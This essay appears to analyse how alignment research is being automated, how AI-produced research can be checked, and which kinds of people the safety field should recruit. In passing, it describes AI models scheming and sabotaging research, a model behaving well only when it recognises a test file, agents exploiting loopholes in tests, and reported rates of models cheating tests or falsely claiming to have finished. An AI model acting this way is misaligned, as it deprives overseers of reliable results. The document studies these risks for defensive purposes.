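These studies look worst for a junior researcher whose only skill is carrying out specified experiments. At one method per working day, she would need about seven months to try the roughly 150 methods the agents tried on a typical failure. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees. Kirgis's agents also did the engineering without help, even though they failed as researchers. Demand for her work might last longer on large production models, where training is slow and expensive and the April method made no clear difference, but few newcomers get to work on such models.

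A senior researcher who proposes ideas is in a stronger position, but only for some kinds of ideas. If a problem already has good tests, her suggestion is one more candidate among the 150 that agents can try, and the August study found no benefit from starting with such suggestions. If the problem has no score, her first hypothesis may be no better than an agent's. She adds more by recognising that a dataset is too small, that a negative result proves little, or that the approach needs to change. Africa's argument that judgement gains value therefore seems right about interpreting results and choosing questions, but it seems to overstate the value of people whose main strength is thinking of methods.

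People who design tests gain the most. Once they make a failure measurable, agents can start working on it the same day. Their work also continues after the tests exist, because stronger models outgrow old tests and agents find loopholes in new ones. Agents may eventually take over this work too, but they couldn't in METR's November tests.

Designing these tests won't necessarily create many jobs, because any number of agents can use the same test. A few excellent designers might supply the whole field with tests for common failures. The field would need more designers if the important failures were rare, appeared only after days of work, or differed from one model to the next. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to need longer and more expensive experiments, which would slow the agents down. A badly designed test would then waste more time and money.

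Newcomers could start with the less glamorous parts of test design, such as reading questions and model responses or searching logs for cheating. This work requires care more than years of experience, though the Arcadia case shows that even someone who knows a task well can miss what an agent is doing. A fellowship could train people for this work by having each fellow build a test, running agents on it, and recording how many of the agents' tricks the fellow finds.

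## 2025 and 2026: checking AI-produced alignment research, and the people it requires

AI agents can start work on a problem once people have built a good test for it, but much alignment research has no test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how anyone could tell whether an AI had done such research well.

### Research that experiments can settle

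Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some alignment work aims to improve a metric, such as how often a model cheats. Other work resembles ordinary science. For example, researchers might give a model a hidden objective, see whether auditors can find it, and then argue about what the result means. People have a good record of judging this kind of research because another experiment or a mathematical proof can often settle the argument.

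Conceptual research has neither. It includes defining what it means for a system to have goals, anticipating how AI might escape control, and deciding whether the evidence about a model justifies releasing it. People can judge such work only by thinking and arguing about it, which has left many disagreements unresolved in philosophy. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't obvious whose judgement an AI or a recruit should learn.

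In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. Someone has to work out what each number measures before any of them is useful. An agent could therefore run a sound experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion, so a person checking its work needs to understand the question as well as the code.

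Carlsmith hopes to automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who miss them do better with AI help. They could also keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can reproduce those results with the AI's help. The right answers are already known in both cases, so AI could run many such experiments and compare methods. Carlsmith admits that these experiments are harder to set up in the subjects most like conceptual alignment research, where people agree less about the right answer.

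He sees three ways for the plan to fail. First, people may be unable to evaluate the research. Second, the AI may be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, and may sabotage the research or withhold its best ideas. A manager whose reviews catch an employee's honest bugs may still miss bugs the employee hid on purpose, so work from an AI that may be scheming needs much stricter checking. Third, developers may not invest enough time, computing power, data or staff.

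The shortage of staff could also prevent automation from working. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent research and few experts who can give an AI feedback. People who can judge research well can therefore help by providing training data before automation and checking the research during it. Carlsmith thinks AI could continue the research while people examine it and intervene only when they find a problem.

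### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to find

In May 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argued that people might miss problems in AI-produced alignment research even if the AI isn't scheming. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, concerns hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is prone to systematic error. It gives four reasons to expect AI's mistakes on these tasks to be harder to catch than people's.

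The first is that developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes every error they catch, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. The agent now makes about a quarter as many errors, but the same reviewers would catch only 35% of them, down from 74%.

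AI may also make mistakes that few human researchers would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming and saves it in a file named "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the file name and behave well only during the test. A reviewer can easily fix this once she sees it, but she may not think to check the file name because human researchers rarely make this mistake.

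Some arguments may be beyond human understanding. An agent might, for example, judge a model safe because of a pattern it learned from the internal activity of thousands of earlier models. If the pattern doesn't correspond to any concept people have, a reviewer can check how often the agent has been right before but can't follow its reasoning about this model.

The last reason is that AI systems make correlated mistakes, because copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers set during training) and different models often share training data. This matters a great deal when AI also does the checking. Suppose one check misses an error 20% of the time. Ten independent checks would all miss it about once in ten million cases (0.2<sup>10</sup>), while ten identical checks would all miss it 20% of the time.

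Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all copies miss the same 5% of errors and miss the others independently, with each copy missing 20% of all errors.

| How the checks relate | One check misses | All of ten miss | All of a hundred miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | About 1 in 10 million | Practically never |
| Shared blind spot for 5% of errors | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% | 20% |

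With the shared blind spot, running 90 more checks would leave the share of missed errors at 5%. A person who notices 40% of the errors in the blind spot would reduce that share to 3%, even if she is worse than the AI at finding every other kind of error. This is a good reason to keep people involved after AI becomes the better checker on average.

It is also a reason to care about how recruits differ from one another. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share biases too. Ten people who took the same course, read the same essays and learned from the same few mentors may have much the same blind spots, in which case the tenth would catch few errors that the other nine missed.

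The paper argues for its main claim but doesn't compare how often reviewers miss errors in alignment research by AI and by people, which would be needed to confirm the claim. It does cite evidence that current models misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. But people caught these failures, and many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

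### When every result is sound but the conclusion is wrong

Besides checking each piece of research, someone has to combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. Suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that it is. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that a harmless model would always produce and a scheming model would produce a third of the time. If the papers are independent, a scheming model would produce all ten results only once in 3<sup>10</sup> times, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

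But suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the same ten reassuring results as a harmless one. A schemer would then pass about 10% of the time, so the chance that this model is scheming is about

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%.

Each paper may have reported its experiment correctly and stated its uncertainty fairly. The developers went wrong by treating ten papers as ten independent reasons for confidence. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at 9%, but one person who noticed the shared assumption could tell the developers to test it.

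Agents will make this harder by producing far more papers than anyone can compare. Developers could ask an agent to pick the few that matter most, but they would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having AI run a few new studies that capture what the larger body of research found. Another AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, to test how much they had left out. Nobody yet knows whether this would work, but if it did, a handful of people could read everything the assessment depended on.

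In most sciences, later research corrects such errors. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and the mistake did little harm before experiments and a better theory corrected it. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may release it, and may then be unable to correct the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, calls tasks with this risk "unsafe to verify". Capabilities research has fewer of them, because developers can usually run the new model and see whether it does better.

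### What three kinds of alignment work ask of people

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (Forethought, November 2026) divides the work differently, according to what each type would take to automate. It distinguishes two kinds of research from the practical job of making a particular model safer.

| Kind of work | What AI would do | What people could contribute |
|---|---|---|
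| Empirical research | Design and run experiments once someone has said what to aim for | Measures that are worth improving |
| Conceptual research | Clarify what alignment means, how to achieve it and how to measure it | Examples and benchmarks that show what counts as progress |
| Direct alignment work | Make a given model safer, for example by auditing its training data or supervising its training | Ways of using AI for this, and examples of good judgement to train it on |

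He counts the design of tests as conceptual research, although experimenters now do it routinely and often find it the hardest part of their work. This seems right. In the August experiments, agents made rapid progress on tests that people had chosen, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Like Leike in 2023, Cotton-Barratt expects AI companies to automate experiments anyway, so he sees little reason for safety funders to speed up that automation. He would rather prepare for it by specifying what agents should measure and aim for.

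Direct alignment work also needs people because developers might understand how to train an aligned model better than how to measure alignment. In that case, choosing the training method with the best score could produce a worse model than following their own judgement about training. Somebody has to be able to recognise this and overrule the score. That takes close knowledge of how the company trains its models, which outsiders can't easily acquire.

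Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the alignment problem, since AI could then prepare the other work and work out how far to trust it. On this view, the demand for human checkers lasts until AI can do good conceptual research and people have reason to trust it.

### Review capacity at a software company

Ordinary software development offers better data on what happens when AI produces more work than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted).

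The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
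| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because the number of pull requests was also growing. Of every 100 pull requests before the announcement, about 11 got no human review and 39 got a comment. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the announcement. About 99 of those 310 got no human review, a ninefold increase, and 65 got a comment.

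The number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did, so each reviewer did little more careful checking. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company would have needed nearly twice as many reviewers to comment on 39% of the larger volume at that pace. Careful checking therefore seems to increase when more people review, while a heavier load on the same reviewers mostly leads to more approvals without comment.

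The effect of the lost human review on quality is harder to determine. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes from the same developer. The AI reviewers may have been good, or many of the earlier human reviews may have been a formality. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they couldn't rule out that quality suffered, because their measures are coarse and can miss defects, incidents and slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

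The result comes from one company, where developers had no limit on AI spending and chose when to adopt the tools. It also transfers imperfectly to alignment. Customers complain when ordinary software breaks, so the company would eventually learn about many of its missed errors. A missed error in research on scheming may give no sign, so letting careful review decline is more dangerous there.

### Whether more checkers would help

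The case for training many checkers depends on how much research AI produces. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI may produce more work than humans can oversee long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. If people can still understand the work but lack the time to read it, hiring more people is an obvious remedy.

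Academic publishing has the same problem. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Reviewers let them through, even though checking whether a reference exists takes more patience than expertise. Additional checkers could catch many such errors.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting how much material enters review instead of hiring more reviewers. An AI company could do this more easily than a conference, because it decides how many agents to run. But someone still has to choose which results people will check. If AI chooses, it may pass over the errors it can't detect, and if people choose, they use up the time the limit was supposed to save. Choosing at random avoids both problems but ignores how important each result is.

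Random sampling would also let a few people monitor a huge amount of research. If 10 out of 200 randomly chosen findings have serious flaws, then roughly 5% of all findings probably do, whether the agents produced ten thousand or a million. A small team could therefore estimate how often the agents make errors it can recognise, but it wouldn't know which of the unsampled findings are flawed. It also couldn't rule out a single disastrous error, because a sample of 200 from 10,000 findings would have only a 2% chance of including it.

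Other errors are too difficult for most people to catch, however many people check. Carlsmith gives the example of a giant team of average crowd workers evaluating new research in string theory. They probably couldn't judge it even if they broke the work into small pieces or listened to AIs debate it. Adding checkers can even make the verdict less reliable. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a result is sound, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Human judgement on hard-to-supervise tasks is by definition prone to errors of this kind.

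Bowkis and colleagues think that choosing and training judges carefully will probably not be enough, because human judgement has basic limits. They see more promise in breaking a question into parts that people can judge and in training AI on easier tasks whose lessons carry over to harder ones. Good judges would still be useful, because some of the parts would need difficult judgements on which experts would disagree. Someone also has to establish whether the lessons carried over.

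AI may take over much of the checking, as it did within months at the software company, but the evidence from research is less encouraging. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which 103 teams assessed whether published results could be reproduced. Teams of people without AI scored 94%, people with AI help scored 91%, and teams led by AI scored about 37%. AI help made no clear difference to people who could already do the job, and AI wasn't ready to replace them. Studies take time to run and publish, and models have improved quickly, so AI-led teams may do much better now. But a higher average score wouldn't rule out blind spots that the AI shared with the agents it was checking.

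Funders can reasonably pay for more people to do checking that is laborious but within human ability, such as reading code, logs and transcripts, though this is probably also where AI will replace them soonest. A few excellent people are worth far more than many average ones for deciding whether a test measures the right thing or whether ten results share an assumption. Long checking times limit how much anyone can get out of cheap AI labour. The field could therefore use many excellent checkers if it could find them, but it wouldn't produce them by training a hundred average ones.

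Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving teams of non-experts research problems whose solutions people know but the AI does not, then varying how the teams work with AI and review its output. They also suggest telling an AI agent to hide errors in papers and seeing which errors people find with AI help. The results would show a funder how much a tenth checker adds to the first nine.

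### What checking takes, and how quickly people can learn it

Checking research well requires understanding work that someone else did, and Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to find out whether anyone at an AI company still understands its research. Independent auditors would pick an important experiment or change, and the people responsible would explain it without using AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They would need a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does and how the team did the work, and a good understanding of the findings. They wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry can. If they failed, they would have to stop that line of work until they had fixed the problem.

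Companies haven't adopted these audits, but the standard usefully describes the job. The checker has to read unfamiliar code, follow an experiment from its question to its conclusion, and notice when the conclusion goes further than the data supports. The auditors would need the same skills, so the proposal would create some demand for people outside the companies too.

A reviewer also needs to see how the research was done. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that people catch errors only if they can see the part of the process where the errors occur, trust the AI neither too much nor too little, and work to a recorded standard. For example, if an agent ran an experiment 50 times and reported only the best run, an inexperienced reviewer could discover this by reading the logs, but even a brilliant one couldn't tell from the finished paper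 alone.

People who can already program could plausibly learn to read agents' logs and code in weeks or a few months. Practising on research with planted flaws would give them quick feedback, whereas an ordinary research project takes months and may never reveal whether a newcomer's judgement was right. Suppose a trainee reviews 100 pieces of research, 50 with a serious flaw and 50 without, so that she gets no credit for flagging everything. Someone who would catch 80% of such flaws in the long run will typically find 40, and someone who would catch 60% will find 30. That difference is just about large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

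Newcomers who lean on AI while they learn may not develop these skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers used a programming library that was new to them. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average weren't significantly faster. Checking requires much the same abilities, so a training programme should have people do some of the work unaided, even if they will never work that way in a job.

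Experience also seems to matter. He and colleagues cite research that found that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap between them and less experienced ones. Some of what experienced developers know is hard to put into an exercise. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes expert taste as the intuition to know whether a strange result is a bug or an important discovery. A newcomer who has seen few real results has little to compare a strange one with.

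The conceptual part of checking is probably the slowest to learn, because nobody can mark trainees' answers with confidence. A teacher can't plant a mistaken view of what makes an AI dangerous in an exercise as easily as a coding error, because experts disagree about which views are mistaken. Trainees could practise on old disputes that evidence later settled, but the field is young and has few of these.

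Trainees who practise on planted flaws may also learn to spot only the kinds their teachers thought of. A programme could check for this by testing its graduates on kinds of flaw it never taught. If they improve only on the kinds it taught, developers could probably train an AI on the same examples and soon have it do the job more cheaply.

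## 2026: recruiting experienced researchers and domain experts over new graduates

A professor who has run a laboratory for 15 years has already learned which strange results matter in her own field, something that may take a newcomer years. She may need only months to learn enough about AI to apply that judgement to safety research. Anthropic made roughly this argument in autumn 2026 when it opened a residency for established technical leaders, noting that many senior AI researchers, including its own, began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. It also thinks that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve, and that senior people in quantitative fields are often good at both.

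Experienced recruits also spend less time in training and should need less supervision, which employers described as scarce in late 2025. Many of these recruits can supervise others.

These advantages take a while to appear. Anthropic will give each resident a mentor and a problem that its own researchers have outlined, so a resident starts by using senior staff's time and doesn't yet set an agenda, which is the skill the company says it wants. She should make up for that time fairly quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she takes three hours of a mentor's week for six months, or 78 hours, and then supervises two juniors for five hours a week each. After eight weeks, she has given as many hours as she used. A new graduate who needs five hours a week for two years uses 520 hours and, supervising at the same rate, makes up for them only at the end of her third year.

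### What each kind of expert would do

Machine-learning researchers have the least to learn. Someone who has trained large models can tell when an agent's result comes from a badly chosen setting rather than the method it was testing. They could also help find out why a method that works on small models has no clear effect on a production model, as happened in Anthropic's April trial.

Mathematicians and theorists face more competition from AI, which already solves many problems that someone else has stated precisely. Mathematicians whose main skill is proving other people's conjectures may soon be in the same position as junior programmers. Being good at choosing definitions, or at noticing that a theorem assumes something no real model satisfies, gives a mathematician a better chance of staying useful.

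Security professionals have experience with opponents who hide what they are doing, which most scientists lack because the errors they look for are honest ones. That experience would be valuable if an AI might be sabotaging research on purpose. Security experts would also test agents' containment by trying to break it, and would protect models from theft. RAND's profile *Tahira Nisa Mammen* describes one such recruit, who spent 20 years at the US National Security Agency, founded its AI Security Center in 2023, and now helps lead RAND's AI security team. A new graduate with good AI tools can't reproduce that background, though we can't tell from one career how many people like her the field could attract.

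A project in ordinary software security suggests how such experts might check AI's work. The volunteers who maintain open source software receive large numbers of AI-generated vulnerability reports, some correct and some worthless. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, the initiative has funded security engineers since May 2026 to work alongside these volunteers. The engineers establish which findings matter in practice before passing them on, help with the repairs, and write down their methods for others to use. Checking agents' safety research would be similar but harder, because nobody can directly test a claim that a model isn't scheming the way an engineer can often test a reported vulnerability.

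Social and cognitive scientists know how to measure things they can't observe directly and how people misjudge evidence. They could run the experiments Bowkis and colleagues proposed, in which teams review AI-produced research with different kinds of AI help. Philosophers, economists and lawyers could write the examples of good reasoning that conceptual research lacks. In its job advertisement *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, Anthropic seeks experts in these fields to build tests of how well its model Claude reasons about questions with no single checkable answer.

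Such tests may help automate the hardest part of alignment research, but they may also just make Claude better at law and economics. Anthropic runs a parallel fellowship for scientists and engineers. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that the company now uses datasets and evaluations from a pilot group of more than 20 scientists and engineers in training Claude. A safety funder shouldn't count every expert who joins an AI company this way as a safety recruit.

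Experienced managers, who can relieve researchers of planning and staff problems, need to know the least about AI. They still need enough background to notice that a project has stalled when the researcher hasn't admitted it.

### The programmes

The Anthropic Residency is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers, and doesn't require a background in machine learning. It lasts six weeks, three months or six months. Residents get time to study, a computing budget and access to Anthropic's strongest models.

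MATS is launching its own residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. The Bridge track is for experienced people from neighbouring fields, such as professors on sabbatical. The Anchor track offers a two-year post as a staff researcher, and the Incubation track supports founders of new agendas or organisations. Residents work much more independently than Anthropic's, and all but the founders apply with their own research plan. The safe automation of alignment research, including ways to keep AI-assisted research checkable, is one of the areas MATS most wants to support. The residency doesn't require a doctorate or previous work in AI safety, but the Bridge track isn't open to people new to research.

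Two smaller programmes are for security professionals. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior people in security, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which added it in the autumn. The *AI Security Fellowship* lasts four months and is part-time and remote, so its fellows can keep their jobs.

M3 grew out of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists run by the field-building organisation Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* explains that two of the residency's first 27 residents started Lateral Workshop, a free three-day programme for experienced professionals considering a move. In May 2026, Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* advertised a year-long salaried residency for experienced researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs.

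The table converts pay to a three-month rate and adds two programmes for newcomers to AI safety.

| Programme | For whom | Length | Pay per three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Residency | Established technical leaders | 6 weeks to 6 months | $87,500 to $125,000 |
| Anthropic STEM Fellows | Scientists and engineers with a doctorate and several years' experience | 4 months | $75,000 to $125,000 |
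| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | Experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law | 4 months | $75,000 to $125,000 |
| MATS Residency | Experienced researchers | 6 to 24 months | $39,000 to $71,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Newcomers to AI safety | 4 months | About $50,000 |
| MATS fellowship | Newcomers to AI safety | 10 to 12 weeks | $15,000 |

Neither big residency has results yet. Anthropic's application deadline was 22 November 2026, and MATS's first residents start in early 2027. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's six-month residency for researchers and engineers from outside AI, which began in April 2022. Over the previous three years, OpenAI's mentorship programmes had led to more than 20 full-time hires, a sixth of its technical staff. Outsiders can evidently make up a good part of a small research organisation. But OpenAI didn't say how many participants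 it hadn't hired, many of the participants were probably not senior, and the work was general AI research.

### What an experienced recruit costs

A three-month Anthropic resident earns about six to eight times as much as a MATS fellow. A MATS fellow also gets about $24,000 for computing over 12 weeks. If the resident used the same amount, her total cost would be three to four times the fellow's.

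Newcomers at AI companies are also expensive. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and roughly $15,000 a month for computing, which comes to about $127,000 over four months. By contrast, Kairos, which had only three staff in January 2026, has concentrated on programmes where each extra participant costs little. Such programmes can still cost a lot per useful researcher if few participants go on to do safety work or if their later employers have to pay for most of the training.

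Differences in pay also matter less when each researcher directs more AI labour. A researcher paid $425,000 a year, the middle of Anthropic's range, costs nearly three times as much as one paid $150,000. If each also uses $1 million of AI labour, the higher-paid researcher costs only 24% more in total, and a fairly small advantage in judgement would justify the difference.

Funders learn more from the cost per year of useful work than from the cost of a programme. Suppose an experienced recruit becomes useful after six months and a new graduate after two years, and each draws the same salary throughout. The middle column uses $220,000, the midpoint of MATS's range, and the graduate's salary is a guess.

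| Years until AI takes over the work | Experienced, $425,000 a year | Experienced, $220,000 a year | New graduate, $150,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $531,000 | $275,000 | $750,000 |
| 5 | $472,000 | $244,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $447,000 | $232,000 | $188,000 |

If an experienced recruit and a new graduate do equally valuable work each year, the experienced recruit on Anthropic's pay is better value only if AI takes over the research within about 2.8 years, or within 5.2 years on MATS's pay. If a year of her work is worth twice as much as the graduate's, she is better value for considerably longer at either salary. The case for experience therefore depends only partly on short timelines, though it depends on them a good deal at the highest salaries.

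### Persuading them to move, and to stay

A tenured professor or a staff engineer has more to give up than a graduate. A six-week placement fits between university terms, so a professor can try the work without resigning. Staying on is harder because most full-time research jobs at Anthropic require a move to San Francisco. The company also won't sponsor visas for its STEM and conceptual fellowships, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*. According to cleverhack, MATS helps with visas, pays up to $25,000 towards relocation and lets residents spend as little as a third of their time in its offices.

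The cost per recruit rises quickly if many residents don't stay in the field. Six weeks of pay at Anthropic's rates comes to about $40,000 to $58,000 per resident. If one resident in four stays, each recruit costs $160,000 to $230,000 in pay, plus the mentors' time with all four. Nobody knows yet what share will stay. There are willing candidates, including experienced professionals who spent months applying for safety jobs in 2026.

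Commitment to safety is harder to judge. Anthropic wants applicants who intend to work full time on making AI safe and beneficial, but its stated aim is that they can continue in AI research after the residency, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Someone who left to make models more capable would meet that aim. A newcomer could do the same, though a senior person would probably contribute more to whatever project she joined. MATS asks applicants what they would do if they weren't accepted, which should help it find people whose careers the program would change.

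A senior recruit's lack of context can also do more damage than a junior's. An expert who treats a model as ordinary software may look for a bug to fix when the problem is what the training rewarded. A junior researcher who makes that mistake wastes a month of her own time and will probably be corrected by a mentor, but a respected professor may lead a whole team into the same mistake. The study time Anthropic offers should help, but a few weeks of reading may not change what someone has believed for 20 years.

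### Whether AI favours experience in the wider economy

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow employment by age group from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that one company's bad year wouldn't look like an effect of AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. In their update of August 2026, the gap was 19%.

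The 19% gap measures how far employment of these young workers has fallen behind that of the comparison group, not the share who lost their jobs. If two groups start with 100 workers each, and one shrinks to 93 while the other grows to 115, the first is 19% behind. Firms can produce such a gap by hiring fewer people without dismissing many, and the update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

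Remote work, rather than AI, could explain why firms favor experienced hires. The work AI can do is mostly computer work, which people can often do from home. Juniors learn less when they rarely meet their seniors, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to hire people who are already trained. Comparing jobs within a firm doesn't rule this out, because its programmers may work from home while its technicians come in. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found much the same pattern when they left out occupations suited to remote work. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of that preference in software and research, because the test excluded those jobs.

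Wu finds no spike in unemployment among graduates. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because people who can't get an exposed job may take another. Suppose a fifth of young graduates would normally work in highly exposed jobs, and those jobs now employ 7% fewer of them. That affects 1.4% of graduates. If half of them find other work, unemployment rises by 0.7 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among normal fluctuations. Many graduates may be working in jobs they didn't train for, which matters to aspiring researchers even if the unemployment rate looks normal.

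All this applies best to AI companies, which recruit safety engineers from the same labour market as other programmers and save money in the same way when AI does a junior's work. It applies less well to nonprofits, because the field is so small that one funder's decision can create or remove more junior posts than AI does. Successful applicants are also far from typical, so we can infer little about them from how the average young programmer fares. The Anthropic Fellows programme accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, or roughly 30 people, according to figures cited by cleverhack.

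Payroll records also can't show whether a junior's work would have been valuable. A company that cuts junior posts may be right that this helps its profits for the next two years, but a funder may reasonably care who can do the research after that.

### Juniors as future seniors

A profession that stops training juniors eventually runs out of senior people. AI safety could avoid that shortage for some time, because universities and companies train physicists, engineers and security experts at their own expense. The field is small enough to hire 100 of them a year without a noticeable effect on other fields. If AI reduces junior hiring everywhere, that supply will shrink too, but slowly, since someone who would have started work in 2026 might not have been senior until the mid-2030s.

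However, no other field trains people in conceptual alignment research. Philosophers and theorists can bring useful habits to it, but somebody has to know the arguments specific to AI and which of them have already failed. Stopping junior recruitment would therefore do the most harm in this area.

An employer acting alone has little reason to train juniors who may leave. Suppose training a junior costs an organisation $200,000 in salary and senior time. She then does work worth $500,000 to the field, but has only a 30% chance of staying. The organisation can expect $150,000 of that value, so it doesn't hire her, though the field would have gained a net $300,000. A funder who values her work wherever she does it can pay for the training, and fellowships partly serve this purpose.

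The need for future seniors is a reason to hire juniors only if people will still be doing the work when those juniors are ready. A junior who starts in 2027 and needs five years to become a senior would be ready in 2032. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the field will still need her then, and half of all juniors become good seniors. The field would then have to hire eight juniors, on average, to get one senior it needs, though the eight would also do some useful work along the way.

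METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that time may be running out for juniors to become senior researchers. AP reported that METR was confident that growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration. But METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Senior researchers matter most on messier tasks, which take juniors longest to learn, and the evidence that time is running out is weakest for those tasks.

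### What newcomers have achieved

Anthropic's own evidence that people can enter the field quickly comes from its fellowship for newcomers. Its residency announcement mentions three results by former fellows, including Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used in their August experiments, and the discovery of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Business Today gives a figure of more than 80% for earlier cohorts, perhaps because recent fellows have had less time to publish.

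Other programmes have had similar successes. MATS says its more than 630 researchers have co-authored over 215 papers, and some founded Apollo Research and Resolution. Apart Research finds people through weekend hackathons and supports the best of them for longer. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) lists among Apart's results a paper in the top 1.8% at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and several new organisations started by alumni. It is a funding appeal, so it naturally gives the best cases, but they do show that a cheap programme can find excellent people nobody had heard of.

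These successes don't quite show that new graduates do as well as experienced people. The figures don't separate recent students from fellows who came to AI safety after, say, ten years as an engineer. Fellows at Anthropic also work under its researchers on questions the company considers important, so some of the judgement behind their papers came from their mentors. And much of this work dates from a time when fellows could prove themselves by running experiments that agents now run.

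New graduates may have a different advantage if they direct AI agents better than older researchers, but older researchers can probably catch up within months. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a 2026 graduate and a 55-year-old professor have had the same four years to learn the tools, though the graduate may have used them more and have fewer habits to unlearn. Anthropic already expects its conceptual fellows to use Claude and its coding tool in their daily work. Learning to recognise a wrong answer in a difficult subject takes much longer than learning to use these tools.

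The professor and the graduate might do better working together. The professor would learn to run agents from someone who does it every day, and the graduate would see how an experienced researcher decides that a result is wrong. She gets little practice at that when she works alone with an AI or at home.

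## 2026: safety staff in AI companies and governments while research is being automated

Where a researcher works affects which decisions she can influence, as well as whom she can learn from. AI companies use their strongest models internally before selling them, so people at those companies decide how much AI labour goes to safety, which results to trust, and whether to go ahead with the next model. Government officials decide what a company must show before it goes ahead. As AI does more of the research, someone who influences one of these decisions may achieve more than a better researcher elsewhere. If so, the field should care more about where its people work than about how many it has.

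### Why location might matter more than numbers

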